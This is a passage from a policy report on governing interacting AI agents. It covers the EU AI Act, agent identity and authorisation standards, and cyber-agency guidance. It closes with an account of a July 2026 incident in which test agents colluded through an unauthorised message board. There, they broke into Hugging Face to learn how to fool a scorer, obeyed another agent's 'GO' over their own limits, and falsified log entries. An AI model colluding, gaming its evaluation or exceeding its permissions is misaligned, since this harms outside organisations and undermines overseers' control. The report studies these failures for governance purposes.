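The high-risk duties will apply to systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This exemption works poorly for multi-agent systems, because an agent's risks can change while its design stays the same. Suppose a bank starts using a credit-scoring agent in November 2027, when its customers fill in the forms themselves. Two years later, most applications come from customers' agents, which have learned what answers raise a score. The duties still don't apply to the bank's agent, because its design hasn't changed.

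### What the Code requires about other AI systems

Four passages in the Safety and Security chapter deal with other AI systems directly:

- A list of model tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk includes "colluding" with other AI models or systems.
- The next item on that list is "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. Together, the two items match the three failures that Hammond and colleagues describe.
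- A list of other risk sources includes a model's access to other AI systems as tools, and its interactions with them.
- The examples of safety measures include techniques for safe "ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents.

The signatory has to take the risk sources into account when it works through the Code's process for assessing a model:

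1. It lists risks that could stem from the model, analyses their sources, and decides which risks are systemic.
2. For each systemic risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If they aren't, it has to hold the model back or add safeguards, then assess the model again.
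4. After release, it monitors the model and keeps its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties, up to date.

A signatory must therefore consider collusion, but it has to test for it only if it concludes in the first step that collusion could create a systemic risk. Four risks always go through the whole process: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Interaction between agents is not on this list, though it could be part of any of the four risks. For example, a good scenario for a cyberattack might involve several agents dividing the work.

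Outside those four, the definition of systemic risk is a serious obstacle. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. If thousands of companies' agents misread delivery dates, as in the server purchase, the losses could be large and widespread. But much weaker models can also misread a date, so the risk probably isn't specific to advanced ones. The same is true of tacit collusion on prices, which the German petrol stations' software achieved without any advanced model. Although the Code names collusion, a signatory could reasonably argue that this kind, the best documented, falls outside the definition of systemic risk.

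The Code is more useful for teams of agents that run on one company's model. The company must test the model in the way it expects people to use it, including with the same tools and surrounding software. A developer that sells a product in which twenty copies of its model work together should therefore test them together. One suitable method is to compare the team with a single agent, as Srinivasan and colleagues did. Developers that run AI systems built on their own models must also monitor the models inside those systems.

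Signatories must also decide who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and includes a checklist. It distinguishes four jobs: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. These jobs resemble that of the safety lead that helped Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of agents, but they are for people and don't extend to another company's model.

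### The server purchase under the Act

The Act's roles are fairly easy to assign in the server purchase if all four companies are in the EU. Suppose the buyer licenses its purchasing agent from a software firm, and the other three companies built their own agents on general-purpose models.

| Agent | Provider | Deployer | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | The software firm | The buying company | No |
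| Sales agent | The supplier | The supplier | No |
| Market-data agent | The market-data firm | The market-data firm | No |
| Freight agent | The freight company | The freight company | No |

None of the agents is high-risk, because buying, selling and shipping servers are not among the listed uses, so the high-risk duties would not apply to them even if they were already in force. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI would not help either. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission issued guidelines on the transparency duties in July. The guidelines are meant to help people recognise AI, and no person takes part in this negotiation.

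The developers of the underlying models may have duties if those models are advanced enough. But the Code's process covers risks to the whole EU market, which do not include a single order that exceeds its limit by a few thousand dollars.

Neither the freight agent nor the purchasing agent would have caused the loss from the misread delivery date alone. The AI Act sets duties and penalties but doesn't divide such losses between companies. The EU's Product Liability Directive compensates only natural persons, so the buyer would have to rely on its contracts and national law.

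The result changes if one agent is high-risk. Suppose an employer's recruitment agent interviews applicants' own AI agents and gives higher scores to those running on the same model as itself because of their style. Applicants whose agents use a different model are then at a disadvantage, although each agent works normally. From December 2027, the recruitment agent's provider would have to address this, because Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. The provider would also have to describe in its technical documentation how its system interacts with other AI systems. The providers of the applicants' agents would have no such duties.

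Two authorities might have to investigate. Under the July amendments, the AI Office supervises the provider if the same company developed both the recruitment agent and its model. A national authority still supervises an employer that uses the agent. If the national authority suspects the provider of breaking the law, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

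### Suppliers, components and counterparties

The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool or service used in it. The agreement must specify what information, technical access and help the provider will receive. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to a rule for agents from different companies, and the European Parliament and Council have now made breaches of it punishable by a fine.

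If the purchasing agent were high-risk, the rule might cover the market-data agent, because the purchasing agent uses its answers. It wouldn't cover the sales agent, which is a counterparty rather than a component. The rule also depends on the provider knowing its suppliers in advance, but an agent that chooses a data service during a negotiation can't wait for lawyers to draft an agreement. Free, open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models, so the rule doesn't cover many of the tools that agents find online.

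*Mind The Gap* claims that the Act's roles collapse, and bases this claim on a similar chain of suppliers. In its example, a company takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The Act can handle this case fairly well. The model's developer provides a model, while the company that builds the agent provides an AI system and has the duties that go with it. Under the Act, a company that turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one becomes the provider, and the original provider must generally help it, including by describing known failure modes. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

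The AI Act's roles work less well when two agents interact and neither is part of the other, because each provider is responsible only for its own agent.

### The argument over single-model rules

At a conference in Washington in March 2026, Patricia Paskov of the research organisation RAND argued that AI governance isn't ready for agents that interact at scale. According to FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), she said that every existing framework, from developers' own safety policies to the AI Act, assesses single models and therefore misses harm that arises when agents interact.

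Paskov cited research from the UK's AI Security Institute on tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol. The share of tools that take actions, rather than only supply information, rose from 24% in late 2024 to 65% in early 2026. She also presented early results from her own tests of how agents influence one another. Agents approved 5% of policy-violating requests at baseline, 11% when a simple prompt called for coercion, and 14% when it called for persuasion. A test without such pressure would miss the increase.

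Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz had viewed EU rules more favourably seven months earlier. They described the Code as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interaction between agents, although they considered it only part of what was needed. The text supports their description, since it names collusion, miscoordination and conflict. Many of the EU's duties are also arguably broad enough to extend to multi-agent systems. Under the Code, signatories should interpret the commitments in light of their purpose, so that they stay relevant as AI develops, and should consider the software into which others may integrate a model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Article 15 of the Act sets a similar duty for high-risk systems.

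Paskov is right about what EU rules assess, but her claim is too sweeping if it means that they ignore interaction. Under the Code, each company tests its own model, estimates its risks and decides whether to release it. Nobody has to examine how several companies' models interact. The Code encourages companies to share test methods and infrastructure, but doesn't require joint tests.

Her experiment also suggests how far existing duties could extend. A developer can test alone whether its agent gives in to a pushy counterpart, by using another copy of its own model to apply the pressure. It can also test alone for cheating that spreads through a team of agents, as in Vaid's experiments. It would be much harder for one developer to study price-fixing between agents from five companies, each with its own instructions and private data. Interpreting the duties broadly can therefore improve the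 tests that companies already run, but it can't give anyone access to a rival's agents or the authority to organise a joint test.

### Enforcement and guidance in 2026

Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand access to general-purpose models and order companies to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before that date (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A small team will probably struggle to check companies' work on specialised questions such as collusion, especially because the Code lets companies choose their own tests.

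*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has sent developers its first formal requests for information. The requests cover security, independent testing and monitoring after release. In October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other companies' systems, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

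These cases raise the question of how the Act applies to unreleased models. This matters for multi-agent systems because developers often run large groups of agents internally before they release a model. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office can use its powers on models still in testing. The Act is a product law built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and the AI Office can't recall a model that nobody has released. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests that regulators clarify what safeguards they could demand instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a problem.

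The Commission has also paid for research on agents, including *Agentic AI: State of play* (Gabaliņa, Yevdokymova and Zepcan, 2026). The paper uses "agentic AI" to mean several specialised agents that work together, much as the OECD does. Like the OECD's paper on definitions, it doesn't change anyone's duties.

The Act requires the Commission to write formal guidelines on the duties for high-risk systems and on the rules for suppliers. The Commission could use them to explain, for instance, whether a service that an agent chooses by itself counts as part of the system, and how a provider should test for interaction with agents it doesn't control.

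### The delayed European standards

Standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into procedures that engineers can follow. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, has worked on AI standards since 2021 but missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay is one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

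The Code was finished in less than a year. Drafting began in September 2024, and the Commission confirmed that the Code was adequate in August 2025, one day before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab, who compared the two processes at the Washington conference, thinks formal standards are slow partly because they need broad consensus. The Code's chairs were independent experts who could settle disputes faster. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz expected JTC 21 to produce standards to replace the Code by 2027, which looks optimistic given these delays.

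The wait matters for interacting agents because Article 15 doesn't specify how a provider should show that its system can cope with other systems. A standard could require tests against several common agents, including one that sends misleading messages and one that uses a familiar term in an unusual sense. The second test might reveal the kind of misunderstanding that delayed the servers. But a company would need to meet the standard only for a high-risk system, so none of the four companies in the server purchase would have to run that test.

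## Technical standards for agent identity, communication and security

The delayed European standards cover how a provider tests its own high-risk system. When two companies' agents first interact, they have a more basic need for a shared way to identify who they are dealing with. Common formats already exist for connecting agents to tools and to one another, but they mostly leave each company to decide whether to trust the other's agent.

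### What two unknown agents have to establish

Suppose the purchasing agent finds a cheaper offer for its servers from a supplier that the buying company has never used. Before the two agents make a deal, a standard would have to help them answer four questions:

- Who is the other agent? An impostor could have set up an agent under a name much like the supplier's.
- For whom does it act? If the servers never arrive, the buying company needs somebody to sue.
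- What may it do? An agent can belong to a real supplier and still have no authority to offer a 30% discount.
- What record will remain? If the companies later disagree about the price, they need evidence that neither could have altered alone.

Payment companies have arrived at a similar list. On a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026), Caroline Louveaux of Mastercard described four safeguards for agents that make payments: checking that the agent is legitimate, protecting its credentials, making sure the consumer authorised the purchase, and keeping records for disputes. Mastercard can build these into its network because shops and banks must accept its rules to use it. Agents dealing with strangers' agents on the open internet have no shared network to enforce such rules. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites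 research on agents in finance concluding that merchants have no basis for trusting unfamiliar code without verifiable credentials and clear rules on who bears a loss.

### One exchange through MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, connects agents to one another. The server purchase could use both:

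1. The purchasing agent's software connects to its own company's ordering system through MCP. The system returns a list of tools, such as one for reading the budget and one for placing an order, and describes the input each tool needs.
2. The agent obtains permission to use them. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, explain that MCP relies for this on OAuth, a common standard for letting one program use another. The company issues a token, a digital pass that specifies what its holder may access and for how long.
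3. The purchasing agent reads the supplier's "agent card". This is a file in A2A's format with the sales agent's name, skills, web address and accepted login methods.
4. The purchasing agent logs in and sends a task, in this case a request for a quote. The sales agent can answer, ask for more information or report that it is still working. The task has its own identifier, so both agents can return to the same negotiation days later.
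5. The sales agent sends a quote. The purchasing agent accepts it and records the order in its own company's system through MCP.

| Question | What the protocols settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the other agent? | A format for the agent card and standard ways to log in | Who vouches for a company that the buyer doesn't know |
| For whom does it act? | A place on the card to name the organisation behind the agent | Whether that organisation accepts responsibility for the deal |
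| What may it do? | Which of its own company's tools the purchasing agent can use | Whether the sales agent has authority to offer this price |
| What record remains? | An identifier that links the messages in one task | What each company must log, in what form and for how long |

Neither protocol would have prevented the misread delivery date, because neither defines what a field such as "deadline" means. An industry group for freight or hardware could define such terms more easily than the maintainers of a general protocol.

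The spending limit is partly a technical problem. A basic OAuth token might let an agent place orders without capping the amount. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by two NIST engineers, describes an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more detailed permissions. A token could then cover, for example, one order of up to $20,000 from a named supplier, though the ordering system would still have to check whether the company had since lowered the limit.

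Agents also choose tools partly by reading descriptions that the tools' publishers write. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six cyber agencies from five countries, warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The agencies recommend that descriptions follow a consistent format and avoid persuasive language. They also warn of "squatting", where an attacker publishes a malicious tool or agent under a name that resembles a legitimate one.

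MCP also lets an agent ask a person for more information during a task. This can prevent mistakes, but NIST warns that somebody could use the feature to obtain passwords. The protocol's documentation advises against requesting sensitive information this way, but an attacker can ignore this advice.

### Identifiers and registries

Many people give an agent their own password so that it can work for them. If an employee does this with an agent that orders servers, the supplier's records will show that the employee placed the order, and the company can't cut off the agent without also locking out the employee. NIST therefore recommends that every agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the person or system operating it.

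A registry could extend this to companies that don't know each other. In one design, the buying company proves its legal identity to the registry once, and the registry certifies the company's cryptographic key. The company uses that key to sign a credential for each of its agents, stating what the agent may do and when the credential expires. The supplier then checks the company's signature on the agent's credential and the registry's signature on the company's key. The supplier has to trust the registry, but doesn't have to know the agent or the company in advance. Web browsers check the identity of websites similarly.

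Such a registry would list companies and leave them to track their own agents. This would avoid a problem raised in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, which warns that the number of agents may grow too fast for one global inventory to register them all. ITU suggests that the platforms where companies build agents could record basic facts about each one, including its creator, owner, data sources and deletion date. These records would be much more useful if every platform used the same fields, but ITU lists consistency as an unsolved challenge.

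The six cyber agencies recommend that an organisation keep an internal registry of individual agents, refuse access to any agent that isn't in it, and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. This is sensible for a company's own agents, but applying it to outsiders would block every new supplier until someone had added its agent by hand.

An identifier also reveals little about the software behind it. At the Washington conference described in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford pointed out that a user has no reliable way to tell whether a provider has changed the model since yesterday. A company could test a supplier's agent on Monday and negotiate with a different model, under the same identifier, on Tuesday. One remedy, which the cyber agencies also recommend, is attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement of what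 software it is running. Attestation can show that an agent hasn't changed since someone tested it, but not that the test was adequate.

Consumers' agents are harder to identify. Companies don't control them and, as NIST notes, may be unable to distinguish them from people, especially when customers give their agents their passwords. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at ways to bind an agent's credential to its user, but this work is at an early stage. A registry would also need strict checks on who can register, or it would remain open to Sybil attacks.

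### Delegation from one agent to another

An agent may pass part of its work to a second agent, which may pass part of that to a third. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that OAuth can handle one program acting for another, but the record of who authorised what may become fragmented over longer chains. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists this "recursive delegation" among the cases for which agents need robust authorisation.

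Engineers are working on a specification called Transaction Tokens, which would carry information about the original authorisation from agent to agent and help ensure that each agent passes on less authority than it received. The cyber agencies also want every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants behind it.

Reducing authority at each step doesn't guarantee that the total stays within the limit. If the purchasing agent can spend $10,000 and creates four helpers with limits of $5,000 each, every helper has less authority than the agent, but together they can spend $20,000. The company could divide the $10,000 among the helpers, but each would then have only $2,500, which is probably too little to buy a server. Or it could have all four draw on a single balance that the ordering system reduces after each purchase. This is more flexible, but it works only if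 every order passes through that system, and a helper run by another company might order elsewhere.

### Withdrawing an agent's credentials

If someone hijacks the purchasing agent, the company needs to tell every counterpart to stop trusting it. It could publish a list of withdrawn credentials, but the list protects only counterparts that check it. NIST favours credentials that expire quickly, so an agent has to keep renewing them.

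The right lifetime for a credential depends on how fast an agent can do damage. A hijacked agent that makes a commitment every two seconds could make 43,200 of them with a credential that lasts a day, and 150 with one that lasts five minutes. But if a million agents renewed their credentials every five minutes, the renewal service would have to handle about 3,300 requests per second. An outage of more than five minutes would stop all the agents, including any in the middle of a deal.

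Withdrawing a credential doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. In *Q&A* (2026), Jennifer Tang of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) explains that an organisation must find out what the agent accessed, changed or exposed, and may lack the logs to do so. She says large companies probably already monitor their agents well enough to notice unusual behaviour, but small companies often can't.

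A standard for trade between agents would also need a rule on offers that an agent signed shortly before its credentials were withdrawn. If all these offers remain valid, the buying company may have to honour a hijacker's orders, but if they all lapse, a company could escape a bad deal by withdrawing its own agent's credentials and claiming an attack. A reliable third-party timestamp would establish when the agent signed, but the companies or a court would still have to decide who should bear the loss.

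### The cost to privacy

A permanent identifier makes an agent easier to hold to account but also makes its principal easier to track. If a person's agent uses the same identifier at a pharmacy, a bookshop and a bank, the three businesses can combine their records on that person. A registry that answers a query before every deal would hold a record of who trades with whom, and anyone who gained access to that record could learn about a company's plans.

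The signature checks described above avoid the second problem because the supplier can do them without contacting the registry. To address the first, an agent could use a different identifier with each business, and only the registry could connect them, perhaps after a court order. But then a seller that cheated customers in one marketplace could enter the next with a clean record. Separate identifiers therefore suit personal agents better than companies that trade in public.

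Logging involves a similar trade-off. ITU describes proposals to reduce the liability of companies that record and disclose their agents' activity. These would give companies a reason to keep evidence, but also a reason to collect more customer data than they need. ITU argues that the people and regions affected should have a say in what companies log and who can search the logs.

### The US agent standards initiative

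The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards and research on agents' identity, and aims to encourage open-source protocols and American leadership in international standards bodies, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*.

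CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its acting director, Austin Mayron, told the panel in India that the new name signalled a shift "away from safety principles, more towards standards and innovation". By October 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest name appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act outside their instructions.

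NIST's cybersecurity centre is running a separate project on agent identity. In the February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identifier should contain, whether it should last for one task or indefinitely, and how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action. They received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk on NIST's next steps. Between the paper and the talk, NIST published its August post on common mistakes and a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The main planned result is a voluntary practice guide for companies, with examples built from commercial products.

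The concept paper concentrates on agents inside an organisation and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the NIST project does not currently cover the purchasing agent's dealings with its new supplier. Starting with internal agents is reasonable, since a company can control both its own agents and the systems they use. Even this narrower task is far from finished. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that the infrastructure agents rely on for identity and access is still maturing. In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, as PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports.

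### Guidance from six cyber agencies

The joint guidance is more specific about what companies should do now. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

In one of its scenarios, which resembles the server purchase, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to trust whatever the procurement agent tells them. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and exploits it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

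To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, checking its authority before every sensitive action, and keeping a single log of everything agents send one another. Agents shouldn't be able to edit this log. The guidance is mainly for one organisation securing its own systems, so the log wouldn't cover all four companies in the server purchase.

The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a person as well when the stakes are high. Requiring several approvals can stop one hijacked agent from acting alone, but this recommendation has weaker support because review by other agents did not reliably help in the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues.

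The agencies also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Engineers ask when a normal action would be unsafe, rather than which part might break. For example, accepting an offer is safe if the price is within the current limit, but not if the limit has just changed, so the analysis leads to a requirement to recheck the limit before accepting. The method suits multi-agent systems because it can find failures in which every part works as designed. However, it requires someone who can examine the whole system, which none of the four companies can do.

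For now, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. They describe the relevant standards as immature and expect agents to behave unpredictably at times. A company that followed this advice strictly wouldn't let an agent sign a $10,000 contract.

### Whether to begin with single agents

ITU recommends in *AI Standards for Global Impact* that standards for multi-agent security start with the governance of single agents. This order makes practical sense because a company can identify, log and limit its own agents without waiting for anyone else, and two companies can't trace a failed deal if neither knows which of its agents took part. ITU also asks for early consideration of unforeseen interactions.

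In Washington, Patricia Paskov raised the usual objection that safe agents can still form an unsafe system. The six cyber agencies agree that analysing components one at a time is not enough.

The two positions are compatible if the first standards leave room for later ones. For example, a standard for one company's logs could require a transaction number that the other company's agent also records, so that an investigator could match the two logs after a dispute. Including the number at the start would take almost no work, but adding it after every company has designed its logs would mean changing thousands of systems. The main danger in starting with single agents is that people will treat the first standard as complete.

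Most existing management standards also apply to one organisation at a time. ISO/IEC 42001, which ITU mentions as a possible basis for governing agents, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, but it doesn't provide a format for one company's agent to prove its authority to another's. The University of California, Berkeley's Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile includes advice on multi-agent systems, but it is voluntary, so a company can't assume that its trading partners follow it.

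### The panel at the India AI Impact Summit

Louveaux and Mayron spoke on a panel at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. According to Digital Watch, the speakers preferred voluntary, consensus-based standards to top-down regulation, and they named the OECD as the leading international forum for AI principles and reporting. Carly Ramsey of Cloudflare called for open standards to prevent each region from developing its own rules. Others wanted a role for ITU, the United Nations and the network of AI safety institutes. The recommendations also included technical benchmarks for multi-agent systems.

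The agreement is unsurprising, because an industry association organised the session and, apart from Mayron, the speakers were mostly from companies such as Salesforce, Google, Adobe and Palo Alto Networks. These companies know a lot about how agents work in practice, but they would also pay the cost of binding rules.

Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build communication protocols but neglect tools for reporting incidents, and voluntary standards will probably follow the same pattern. A company has little to gain from a detailed log that a customer could use against it in court. Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab said in Washington that everyone wants standards, but incentives often favour the laxest version or the slowest process. Even on the India panel, Danielle Gilliam-Moore of Salesforce complained that ISO works slowly and wanted governments to fill the resulting gaps.

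The OECD can help countries use the same terms and compare companies' reports, but it isn't set up to write message formats or certify identities, and China isn't a member. In a working paper, Amlan Mohanty (2026) of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras suggests that AI safety institutes lead the development of standards for identifying agents and tracing their actions. The institutes have more technical expertise than the OECD's committees but, like the OECD, can't make companies adopt the standards. Governments could require adoption through procurement or legislation.

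### Measuring how agents behave

A standard can require an agent to be reliable only if someone can measure reliability. In October 2025, the Brookings Institution, Carnegie Mellon University and Berkeley held a workshop on this problem for more than 40 experts, the first in a series with more planned for 2026. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares the field to aviation in the time of the Wright brothers, with impressive demonstrations but not the reliability needed for everyday use. Agents have improved a great deal since the workshop, but many of the measurement problems remain.

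An average score can hide how consistent an agent is. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of test runs. The first always handles the same nine kinds of order correctly and always fails on the tenth, so a company could avoid giving it that kind. The second fails at random on any order. If each agent attempts every kind of order five times, the first will get nine of the ten kinds right all five times, while the second will do so for only about 59% of them on average (0.9 to the power of 5).

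A score may also be less precise than it looks. Anka Reuel of Stanford University told the Washington conference about an agent that screened people for benefits with a reported accuracy of 90%. Once she accounted for uncertainty, its true accuracy could have been anywhere from 72% to 100%. A government deciding whether to rely on such an agent would want to know where in that range its accuracy fell, and whether its mistakes were wrongful refusals or wrongful approvals.

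Tabassi and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from psychology, medicine and political science, which have long measured things that nobody can observe directly. Researchers in those fields ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to, covers all of it, and predicts what happens outside the laboratory. A test of how well a purchasing agent answers questions about contracts might do badly on all three. Having the agent negotiate small, real orders would be a better test, but it would cost more and take longer.

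According to the UK AI Security Institute's figures, most MCP tools could take actions by early 2026, so testing whether an agent gives the right answer has become a poorer guide to what it might do. The figures are a rough measure of risk because they don't separate a tool that edits a calendar from one that transfers money.

Tabassi and colleagues want more research on multi-agent systems, among other areas. They ask how to evaluate one agent's behaviour within a network, and how to predict what the network will do when the agents' goals only partly match. They expect some patterns to appear only after deployment, so testers would need to keep monitoring the systems. Tang makes a similar point about evaluating agents from different developers, and calls current approaches "still quite early".

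As a simple first step, the cyber agencies suggest repeating an agent's tests with other agents present and comparing the results. Experiments by Vaid and by Srinivasan and colleagues show how large the difference can be. A standard could require developers to publish both sets of results. For agents from different companies, it would also have to specify who supplies the other agents and who pays for the test.

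## The July 2026 break-in by AI agents and the policy response

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity test that each was meant to complete alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. This fits what Hammond and colleagues call collusion.

### An attack to learn how a test was scored

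*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

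The trouble started with tasks the agents couldn't solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had found the answer. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were found, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

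Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack peaked quickly took part. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it had no permission to harm an outside system, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. It treated a message from an unfamiliar agent as if it came from its principal. A few agents refused to take part, and some objected to particular tactics.

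OpenAI believes this unauthorised communication arose from training in which it taught agents to work in teams. If so, companies that train agents to cooperate may also get cooperation they don't want.

### The limits of a six-day investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI set the period they could examine, agreed seven questions with them in advance, and could remove non-public information from their report. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. They say OpenAI removed some context about this model's training and use, but nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

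The investigators' other problem was the amount of material, which more time alone wouldn't have solved. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model also made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

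The number of agents is therefore better established than their motives. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI also calls the search for solutions a main cause. These accounts partly overlap, since different agents gave different reasons. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' investigations.

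### One company ran every agent

This should have been the easiest kind of multi-agent system to govern, because OpenAI ran every agent, an arrangement the Australian study calls singular governance. OpenAI could read all the agents' messages and stop them without anyone else's consent. The table shows what happened instead, according to OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
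| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and the internet without permission |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity causes an outage; the security team repairs the system and clears the board, but those in charge don't know what the board was for |
| 8 July | Agents in the new test set up another board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
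| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and announces it |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

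OpenAI used software to monitor agents' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in this test. It also left out protections that its public products have. In later experiments, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

On 7 July, OpenAI had no reason to describe these agents as a multi-agent system, because it had planned thousands of separate test runs. A law requiring extra checks on "agentic AI", in the OECD's sense of several coordinated agents, would probably not have applied until the agents began to coordinate. Such a law would be safer if it applied whenever agents could reach one another, whatever their operator intended.

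Singular governance also describes who controls the agents, not who can get hurt. Hugging Face ran none of them.

### Reporting rules based on harm

California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. State officials said the break-in didn't meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will have a shorter deadline of 72 hours. But Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that those states use essentially the same definition as California, and that no escape by AI agents has clearly met it yet.

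OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the office found OpenAI's documents insufficient, as well as those Anthropic had supplied about a model that gained access to three outside organisations. The office then sent both companies formal requests for information.

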